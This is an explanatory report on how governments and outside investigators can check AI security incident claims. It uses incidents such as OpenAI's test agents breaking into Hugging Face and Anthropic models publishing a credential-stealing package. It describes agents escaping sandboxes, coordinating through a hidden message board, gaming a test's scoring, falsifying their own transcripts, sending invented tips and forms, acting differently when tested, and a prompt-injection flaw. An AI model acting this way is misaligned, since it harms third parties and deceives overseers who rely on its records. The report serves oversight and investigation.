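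| Package registry | Which account published a file, what the file contained, and when it appeared and disappeared | How many of the downloaded copies ran |
| Public code platform | The account, text and time of each message or proposed change | Whether a person or a model wrote it |
| Another government | Contacts with systems in its own country | Anything it knows only because the reporter told it |

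None of these records identifies the model. An address can lead to the developer's building, and an account can lead to one of its customers, but any model or employee there could have sent the same traffic. The records also don't show causes inside the developer's network, such as a wrong proxy setting. Nobody can count on a foreign government to notice an incident unprompted, because a network connection leaves traces only on the machines that carried it, whereas radioactive material can drift across a border and set off a detector there.

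Motive is just as hard to determine from outside. Anthropic did not name its package, but some people think it was anthropickit, which has an entry in the vulnerability database OSV. When installed, anthropickit tried to send the user's private login keys and passwords to an outside address. The entry attributes "clearly malicious intent" to the package's publisher. If this was Anthropic's package, a model published it to win a security exercise, and nobody could have learned that from the package itself.

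The match is only a guess, because many malicious packages steal credentials. Hacktron's *anthropickit @999.9.9* is a copy of the entry retrieved on 23 June, five weeks before Anthropic's report, so the entry cannot have been based on that report. PyPI could probably confirm or rule out the match from its upload times and the account's email address. It could also check the number of versions, since Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that the model had published three.

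### What outsiders could confirm in 2026

PyPI could also confirm on its own that the package was public for about an hour. It could not confirm that fifteen systems ran the package, because a registry counts only downloads. The systems' owners could not confirm the total either, because each knows only about its own machines. Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at fifteen. If it counted the machines that sent data back to the model, it missed any that ran the package but blocked the outgoing connection.

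The visa applications are a simpler case. A test model from Anthropic submitted 20 of them through the US State Department's public website, and the department processed none, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The department can count and read the forms, look up when they arrived, and check whether anyone broke into its systems. It would have had trouble telling that a model had filled them in, and it could not have known what instructions the model had.

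Wang and colleagues recount that Australia began investigating an OpenAI agent in September 2026 because it had got into official health portals, including one with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. If the portals kept good logs, their operators can establish which restricted pages the visitor opened, when, and with which sign-in. But they need OpenAI to tell them that the visitor was an agent and what task it was working on.

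When an agent contacts a person, that person becomes a witness whose account can be checked alongside the log. The Vietnamese article *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* mentions an agent that tried to persuade an engineer to approve malicious code for an open-source project. This appears to be the incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The project's maintainer could confirm the messages, the account and the proposed code, but only AISI could confirm that a model was behind them, because it ran the test. A government that tests models is therefore an unusually good witness, though AISI may have had to rely on the developer to tell it exactly which version it was testing.

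A recipient can lose much of this evidence if a report arrives late. PJ Media reports that on 18 July another Claude model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a website for the Philadelphia police. The police said that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the submission left to check.

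### Many reports, one witness

The police can look up when the tip arrived. But they rely on Anthropic for the date it discovered the tip, so their statement is not independent evidence of that date. An official statement can mix first-hand knowledge with claims repeated from others, and a recipient has to separate the two.

News reports can blur the difference further. PJ Media writes that a State Department official "confirmed" the 20 applications, which makes the department sound like a second witness. In UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the official says that Anthropic informed the department of them. If so, the number may have come from Anthropic rather than from the department's own count. Either way, the department knows first-hand that it processed none of them.

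The accounts also give different years. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the remaining one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both months in 2026. UA.News gives no year. Its article cites the Anadolu news agency, which cites Axios, which got the information from officials. The best evidence of the date is the log of the server that received the forms, so collecting more articles won't settle it.

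The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page lists 16 reports of the incident involving the PyPI package. One is Anthropic's own post, and another, from BleepingComputer, begins "Anthropic said today". Sixteen reports can make a claim look well supported even if all of them trace back to one company. Repetition can also make a guess look better supported than it is. The security company Corgea singles out anthropickit as the likely package, partly because another company, Aikido, had done so.

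A secondhand account can also seem more reliable because a respected institution published it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a monitor run by an intergovernmental organisation, but an AI system wrote the summary. The entry carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It is useful for finding the original sources but should not count as one of them.

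To find the first witness, the recipient traces each claim back through its sources to somebody who saw the event or keeps a record of it. Reuters and the Guardian both reported that Google's Gemini stopped after entering three organisations' systems during a test in May, and both got the claim from Google. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* treats the details of the case as provisional because Google had published no technical report. The three organisations could tell from their logs whether the activity stopped, but not whether the model chose to stop.

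Shared mistakes can help trace where a claim came from. Unpwned's *Anthropic's Claude Uploaded Malware to PyPI and Breached Three Organizations* (2026) dates BleepingComputer's article to July 2025, a year too early. If a second article has the same wrong date, one of them probably copied the other.

Readers also need to trace a denial to its source. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic Incident* that the security firm StepSecurity was not the company whose scanner ran the package, and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Anthropic's written confirmation is good evidence if Anthropic identified the victim correctly, but a search of StepSecurity's own logs would be evidence even if Anthropic had identified the wrong company.

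### Re-running the incident

Outside records can show what the agents did in State B, but they provide little evidence of why the agents got out. A recipient who can't inspect the developer's network can try to reproduce the incident.

The easiest check is to give the same task to the public version of the model, but this version may behave differently from the one in the incident. The Anthropic models in the July report ran without the safeguards that the company adds for customers. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on their reconstructions of reported incidents, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to 30 of them, so they could not learn what the model would have done in those cases.

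A recipient can also use a substitute model. This has some support from Wang and colleagues, who found that differences between the reconstructions explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained only 2%. But the choice of model matters a great deal for some hazards. When a web page or an email contained hostile instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of its sessions. State B should therefore try several substitutes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that investigators still have no established way to say how uncertain a finding from a substitute is.

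The most informative method is to rebuild the setting, as ROGUE-AI does. It breaks a report's causal claim into five parts: the task, the environment, the hazard, the agent's action and the harm. AI agents then build a version of the setting with the hazard and a control without it. They take details only from the report and its primary sources, and fill gaps with neutral defaults. A model from another company reviews their work. A scripted reckless agent must cause harm in the version with the hazard and none in the control, which shows that the harm is possible and depends on the hazard. After each session, ordinary code inspects the files, sent emails and payments to decide whether harm occurred, so the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's account.

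Wang and colleagues made 108 of these replications, covering 96 incidents, and usually ran each version three times with each of five current models. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. In the Medicare replication, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 control sessions. This result makes it plausible that a saved sign-in could lead an agent into such a portal during ordinary work.

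The study's headline figure, that it reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, needs more caution because it counts a replication as a success if any model caused harm even once. In the main runs, 32 of the 108 replications passed the study's statistical test, 23 showed some harm but too little to pass, and two showed harm but had no control for comparison. The other 51 showed none. The researchers then reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51 with older or weaker models, and in 16 more in later rounds, for example after giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing product detail. The result for the incident in question matters much more to a recipient than the overall rate.

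Researchers can rebuild some incidents only in part. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the beginning of the break-in at Hugging Face, when agents that could not finish their tasks asked other agents for help. Of 35 such agents, 11 posted requests when the configuration listed a shared message board, but none of the 70 agents in the test posted anything when it listed a read-only page instead. The researchers could not rebuild the escape that followed, because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure.

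### What a re-run can and cannot settle

EchoLeak was a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft patched it. But it is one of 12 incidents that Wang and colleagues could not reproduce, because the model they used identified the hidden instructions as an attack and refused to follow them. For seven of the other 11, the reports included the harmful command but little of the conversation that led to it. A failed re-run may therefore mean only that the model was different or the report was too brief.

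A failure to reproduce the reported behaviour can also be due to chance. If State B rebuilds the test and no agent gets out in 15 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, by the study's 95% bound. If the rate is 1%, State B would see no escape in 15 runs about 86% of the time, but a developer that runs a thousand agents would almost certainly see at least one.

Even a developer with the original model and transcript may not get the same result twice. In one incident in Anthropic's July report, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the incident's transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs. An investigator who saw only the re-runs might have concluded that the report was wrong about the model stopping.

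The model may also notice that it is in a test, which Anthropic warns can change its behaviour. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

A successful re-run shows only that the reported cause can produce the harm. Agents that get out of State B's rebuilt test through the misconfigured proxy might also get out when the proxy is configured correctly, by using a stolen administrator's password. State B can't determine from the first experiment which of these happened in March, but it might be able to from its own logs. If traffic through the proxy leaves from one address and traffic by other routes leaves from another, the address in the three systems' logs will support one explanation over the other.

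Several causes can also operate together. Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions and changed one thing at a time, for example by adding a warning or removing pressure from the task. In 62 sessions, at least two changes each cut the harm by at least half. A report that names a single cause for such a session may identify a real cause but omit another.

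The result also depends on who builds the experiment. When another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions, the two sets agreed on only six. State B and State A should therefore agree on the rebuilt setting before anyone runs it, or each build their own and compare the results.

### Proving which version acted

Every re-run relies on the model under test being the one that caused the harm, or a similar one. By the time State B runs its test in June, the provider may have withdrawn that model or silently updated it under the same name.

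Model-version attestation would show which model produced an output. For every output, the provider's server would create a short record containing the time and hashes of the input, the output, the weights, the settings and any documents the model used. Sealed hardware would sign the record, because a provider that signed it alone could name any model. The server would also send a hash of the record to an outside timestamping service.

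Suppose the hospital's log shows a login at 02:10 on 4 March, and one of the attested outputs contains the command for that login. State B would then know which version of the model issued the command and could ask for a re-run on that version. It still wouldn't know why the model issued the command.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not name any provider that offers such attestation. They see the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems record events automatically as a step toward it, but the Act does not define attestation.

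In the meantime, State B can send the public model a fixed set of questions on the day the notification arrives, and again before each re-run. If the answers change by more than random variation would explain, the provider has probably altered the model or the system around it. If they don't, State B has some reason to think it is still testing the same model, but this gives it no reason to think the developer's test on 3 March used that model.

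## A limited-access investigation: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) give both dates and argue that state law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

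According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed after the agents' first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in and contacted the FBI.

OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents assigned one of these began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. On 11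 July, hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the test was scored.

Much of this detail became public on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and three outside investigators published a 91-page one, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is a useful case for anyone judging an incident from partial records, because the investigators wrote down what they could not see as well as what they found.

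### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days on its premises but spent six, over three visits.

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model had first gained administrator access to the package store on the first of these dates, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. The agreement listed seven questions:

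1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

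The investigators also could not examine events outside the dates their investigation covered. These included agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and further break-ins by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI described in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, which they valued at about $400,000.

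OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could delete any other non-public information. The two sides negotiated wording to mark the deletions, and the investigators stated on the first page that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They could have changed that statement if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention it. The statement therefore gives readers some of the protection they get when a neutral examiner replies "not permitted to answer", though a single sentence covers all 91 pages.

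The statement is consistent with substantial cuts by OpenAI. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning text more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version. Some of the others appear as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and some figures on the scale of the experiments.

### How the sample grew

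On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

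Their first draft said they could not draw confident conclusions. They did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and they had hardly looked at the full message board. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the broader set would take much longer to assemble.

On the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and the flaws the agents had used. Such a search is good at finding more of what the searcher already knows about, but it could easily miss an agent that helped the attack in some other way.

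The investigators then measured how much was missing. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the transcripts contained the writers of only three. This small sample is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI later found the writers of six of the 15 and repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack. It traced 25% of these, and allowing for missed matches, the true share was probably around 30%. OpenAI had selected the transcripts and had an interest in a higher number, so this estimate is easier to believe than a high one would have been.

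So the investigators' second draft was based on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited them back and ran a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing their total to about 1,300.

The investigators learned from the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that PHASEONE, a word they had seen all over the message board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised the work of hundreds of others. They had taken it for a stage in some project.

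The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets. An examiner in State A's case should ask on the first day how the developer assembled its records. If the developer selected them by searching for the names of the three systems in State B, they would be poor evidence that no agent had reached a fourth system.

### Tracing 100 messages

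On the third visit, the investigators repeated their check with the larger set. They took 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that had produced each one. Their appendix lists the results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
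| Found the agent, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action, for an unknown reason | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These numbers add up to 101. According to the accompanying text, the search found 93 actions and attributed six more messages to agents in the set, which leaves one message unexplained. The table probably counts one of those six twice.

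Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, but that the transcripts include only a bit over 90% of the board's activity because most transcripts have small gaps.

A sample of 100 leaves some room around both figures. If the search attributed 99 of 100 messages, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the true share p at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time:

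p^100 + 100 × p^99 × (1 − p) = 0.025

This gives p = 0.946, so the interval runs from 94.6% to almost 100%. For the 93 messages traced to a specific action, the interval runs from 86% to 97%. If the sample really had 101 messages, the lower bounds would be about 95% and 85%. So "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, and the share described as "a bit over 90%" could be as low as 86%.

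The investigators' second estimate agrees with the first. They calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, but then concluded that 3 to 4% was more likely. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers cannot check the correction.

The tracing also tests whether OpenAI withheld transcripts. Suppose it had withheld those of 100 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and that these agents posted as often as the others. About eight of the 100 sampled messages would then have come from agents whose transcripts were missing, and the chance of finding at most one such message would have been about 0.2%. If OpenAI had withheld only 12 agents' transcripts, that chance would have been 74%. Large-scale withholding is therefore very unlikely, but the check could easily miss a handful of withheld transcripts.

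The sample also includes only agents that posted on the main board, so it excludes any agent that read the messages and attacked Hugging Face without posting. Some agents communicated in other parts of the package store or exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the communication through the package store. The investigators found this consistent with what they had seen but did not examine the estimate carefully. Because the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, comparing them would not reveal an event missing from both.

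Outside evidence corroborates the end of the attack. Hugging Face reports that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding around then that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

### Records within the agents' reach

The agents had a motive to falsify their transcripts because they believed the test's scoring software would read them and fail any agent that had cheated. In fact, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

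At least 20% of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in tampering. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, where the record of a command or its result does not match what happened. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators later came across.

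Hashes would not have revealed these falsehoods, because OpenAI's systems saved records that already contained them. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none. They accept that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in a transcript, but argue that agents capable of one would probably have made intermediate attempts first, and the investigators found none of those either. The argument is sensible, but it relies on searches that had missed some of the crude cases.

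Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation ended. By 19 July, according to OpenAI's Black Hat talk, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran the package store, which probably allowed them to edit or delete old messages. The investigators had no transcripts from that break-in. In the transcripts they did have, agents sometimes tried to delete messages but never succeeded, and had little reason to do so. The investigators think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, but they do not rule it out. If OpenAI had deposited a hash of the board with an outsider on 13 July, investigators could have checked whether messages posted by then were later altered.

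OpenAI itself erased an earlier message board. On 4 July, agents used the package store so heavily that it went down, and the security team began to investigate. Two days later OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which it says wiped all the messages. Replacing a compromised system is good practice, but it destroyed evidence from the first ten days of the period OpenAI later chose for the investigation. For those days, the investigators had one transcript and OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

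The investigators had to reconstruct the order of events because the transcripts did not give the time of each action. They estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and these differed from the estimates by a few minutes at most. The report's timeline is therefore reliable for the general course of the attack, but not always for which of two agents acted first.

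### The AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could read only a tiny part of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest had run on an unreleased research model.

These AI analysts searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the investigators to read, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught both errors, the first only after some time, and expect there are others.

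A subtler problem was that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

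Since both analysts ran on the same model, the second opinion was not independent of the first. A model from another developer, as in the ROGUE-AI study, would have been a better reviewer, though OpenAI might not have wanted to show its transcripts to a competitor's model. The investigators also acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied to them. They noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have noticed them.

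This weakness matters most for claims of absence, because nobody could reread all the transcripts to confirm them.

### What the investigation established

The transcripts suggest that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could submit flags without being caught. Early accounts, including those of The Decoder and Arnold and Llerena, said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. But the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board, more than a day before they found credentials for Hugging Face. The scoring explanation fits this order of events as well as the agents' reasoning text, which might be misleading on its own.

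Other claims have weaker support or none:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Supported, as round numbers | The messages match the transcripts, but an AI classifier counted the 700 |
| Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on two models | Supported | The investigators cannot exclude a small share from other models |
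| The agents cooperated on a large scale | Supported | Messages can be followed from the agents that wrote them to the agents that acted on them |
| The agents mainly wanted information about the scoring | Supported, less firmly | It depends partly on reasoning text and on summaries by AI analysts |
| Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | Supported | At least 96 transcripts contain examples |
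| No agent falsified its transcript on a larger scale | Undetermined | A skilful falsification might leave no trace |
| Nobody altered the message board before OpenAI copied it | Undetermined | Agents had administrator rights by 19 July |
| No agent made a serious attempt to deceive people | Undetermined | The searches found only a few, fairly weak cases but could have missed others |
| An outside process stopped many of the agents at about 01:30 on 12 July | Undetermined | The investigators think it likely but did not examine how these transcripts end |
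| A fault in training caused the behaviour | Out of scope | The agreement excluded it |
| OpenAI's repairs will prevent another such incident | Out of scope | The agreement excluded it |
| OpenAI's own report is accurate | Out of scope | The investigators did not see it before publication |

The last row matters because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report, so agreement between the two reports may not be independent confirmation. Software developer Simon Willison observed that OpenAI's report mostly repeated the company's Black Hat talk. He found more new information in the outside report, especially the number of agents involved.

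### Was it independent?

Platformer described OpenAI's decision to give the researchers access as voluntary, and critics saw this as the basic problem. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only seven questions and kept the right to delete material. It could also decline to invite anyone after the next incident. Some critics said no other industry would call such a report independent, and that the law should require access after serious incidents. Others thought three people and six days were not enough, or objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack.

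The investigators partly concede the point about incentives. They write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. They also adjusted emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. But they stand by their substantive conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

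The critics are right that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and the investigators' own admission is the best evidence that this influenced the wording. There is less evidence that it changed the findings. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators twice wrote that their data were inadequate and then received more. Readers probably lost more through the questions the agreement excluded than through the passages OpenAI deleted.

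METR had asked for much deeper access before the August report. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or rebuild the settings, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

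The August investigation was the narrower kind. The investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts for one week, but no training data. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

This limited the answers even to questions that were in scope. The seventh question was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators answered that tasks with no legitimate solution had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. The transcripts support this explanation, but measuring how much the impossible tasks mattered would require running the research model on a version of the test without them and counting how many agents still tried to cheat.

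## Stating what the checks have and have not shown

State B has to report its results to ministers, hospitals and other governments, and most of them will read only a sentence or two. The statement "We checked the developer's records and found no problems" could be true and still mislead them, because they cannot tell which records State B checked or what kinds of problems it could have detected.

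A *bounded finding* states the claim, the records and period examined, who supplied the records, the check, the result, what the check would have missed, and what evidence would change the result. Zhao uses a similar worksheet for claims about AI agents. It has one more entry worth copying, labelled "out of reach", for questions that no record could answer, such as what a person understood when approving an email.

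Here is how State B might write up the claim that the agents reached no other system. The results in this section, like the notification, are hypothetical.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From the start of 3 March until the shutdown, no agent from the test connected to any computer outside the developer's network except the three named systems |
| Records and period | Connection logs of 30 hospitals and universities in State B, 1 to 8 March |
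| Supplied by | The 30 operators. State B asked 40, and ten did not answer |
| Check | Each operator searched its logs for the developer's internet addresses |
| Result | Undetermined. No operator found a connection |
| What the check would have missed | Visits to the ten silent operators, to anyone State B did not ask, or to systems abroad; visits that went through one of the three named systems; visits that the agents deleted from a log |
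| What would change the result | One authenticated connection to a fourth system would contradict the claim. To support it, State B would need at least complete records of the traffic leaving the developer's network and the three systems |

The result is "undetermined" even though nobody found anything, because a claim of absence is much harder to support than to contradict. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which presents a method for estimating harm from incident databases, treats such a result as a valid finding when the evidence cannot support even a rough estimate. This is better than regarding it as a failure to reach a finding, as officials may do.

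State B also needs a short version that stays true when somebody quotes it alone.

| Claim | Short bounded finding | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| The agents reached no other system | Undetermined. Thirty of the 40 operators we asked searched their logs for 1 to 8 March and found no connection from the developer. We cannot rule out visits elsewhere or by an indirect route. One such record would contradict the claim. | "An investigation confirmed that the agents reached no other system." |
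| The developer has preserved 10,000 log records | Supported for about 99% of the records or more. In June the developer produced all 300 records that we picked at random, and they matched the hash we have held since 6 March. We could have missed the loss of a few others, and any change before the developer sealed them. One record it cannot produce would contradict the claim. | "The developer's logs are authentic and complete." |
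| Forty agents took part | Undetermined. The developer's sealed log for 3 to 5 March names 40 agents, but the cloud company's bill shows 1,584 machine-hours where 40 agents would have used 1,440. Idle machines or more agents could explain this, and neither record would show an agent on a machine rented elsewhere. Launch records might settle it. | "Billing records show that the developer hid four agents." |
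| The cause was a misconfigured package proxy | Undetermined. In a test we rebuilt from State A's description, agents got out in 9 of 15 runs with the faulty setting and in none of 15 with the correct one. We did not test other ways out, and we have not seen the settings in force on 3 March, which could support or contradict the claim. | "Tests confirmed that a misconfigured proxy caused the escape." |

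The first statement is too strong because finding nothing doesn't show that there was nothing to find, and it omits the ten operators who never answered. The second is too strong because intact records can still be incomplete or inaccurate.

The third is unfair to the developer. A discrepancy with an innocent explanation is a reason to ask for more records, and State B could lose the cooperation it needs to get them if it makes a public accusation at this stage. The fourth confuses what the setting can do with what it did in March. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise that investigators who have logs but no access to the model should explain what they could not inspect and should not imply a stronger causal claim than their evidence supports.

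### How far a check should move belief

"Undetermined" is the right finding under a strict rule, but an official still has to decide whether to send technicians to the ten silent operators. Intelligence analysts often face this problem. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), says they should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce their risk of being wrong. State B can likewise give a probability, separately from the finding.

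Suppose State B first puts the chance that the agents reached no other system at 50%. Imagine 200 incidents like this one, 100 with a visit to a fourth system and 100 without. A search that catches 60% of visits comes back clean in all 100 incidents without a visit and in 40 of those with one. So 100 of the 140 clean results are correct, and after a clean result State B should raise its belief to about 71%. If the search catches 95% of visits, 100 of the 105 clean results are correct, and State B should raise its belief to about 95%.

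An intact hash leaves the belief at 50%. If the developer's software never recorded the visit, or somebody removed the entry before the records were sealed, the hash is intact in all 200 incidents, so it cannot help State B tell them apart. The hash still lets State B rely on the sealed records in other checks.

In general, if *p* is the starting belief that there was no visit and *d* is the chance that the search would catch one, the belief after a clean search is

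p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The formula assumes that the search never reports a visit that did not happen. The starting belief matters a great deal when the search is weak:

| Starting belief that there was no visit | After an intact hash | After a clean search that catches 60% | After a clean search that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 38% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

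The catch rate is hard to know. In State B's case, 30 of 40 operators (75%) answered. If their searches would find 80% of the connections in their logs, the overall catch rate is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%.

State B can measure the 80% by adding, for example, 20 invented connections to copies of the operators' logs without telling the people who search them. If the searchers find 16, their true rate is probably between 56% and 94%. The overall catch rate is then between 42% and 71%, and State B's belief should be between 63% and 77%. Zhao proposes a similar test for the worksheet method but has not run it. The test would seed records with known violations, delete some of the evidence and see whether checkers still reach the right verdicts.

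Even this range holds only if any visit would have been to one of the 40 operators. If only half of the likely targets are among them, the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, and a clean search raises State B's belief only to 59%.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* draws a similar lesson from the incident that Anthropic's first review missed. It treats a review that finds no incidents as weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its transcripts were complete and its search was sensitive enough to detect them.

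A second search helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two independent searches, each with a 60% catch rate, would raise the belief to 86%. If the same 30 operators repeat the same search, the belief stays at about 71%.

### What grades of evidence hide

Many investigators grade the strength of their evidence with a letter or a word. Readers like these grades because they are short, but different grading schemes measure different things.

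The A, B and C levels in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* rate the source, and they would put State A's whole notification in the top grade. They do not show whether the source saw the event or has an interest in being believed.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) grades an answer "High" if the researchers read the primary report, "Medium" if they could read only part of it or found it quoted elsewhere, and "Low" if they had only press or blog coverage. These grades are a sensible measure of how well the researchers know what a report contains. They don't measure whether the report is true, so State B could read all of a false notification and still grade it "High".

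Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade confidence by access, so in their financial assistant example, the firm's report gives only low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside. A client who kept the assistant's messages might reasonably object. Access is a good guide to how much an investigator can learn about causes, but a poor guide to whether an event happened. For example, a hospital with no access to the developer's systems could use its own log to contradict State A's claim.

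In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, based on access, time and method. At the lowest level, a small team typically spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the highest level, auditors would verify continuously and could detect deliberate deception, but the researchers consider this infeasible today. They also list what an audit at each level would miss.

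However, a single level covers the whole audit, so State B's results on the preserved records and on other systems would get the same level, even though the result on the preserved records is much stronger. If State B must give its whole report one grade, it should use the grade of the weakest claim that the conclusion depends on. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* similarly sets its confidence by the most uncertain factor.

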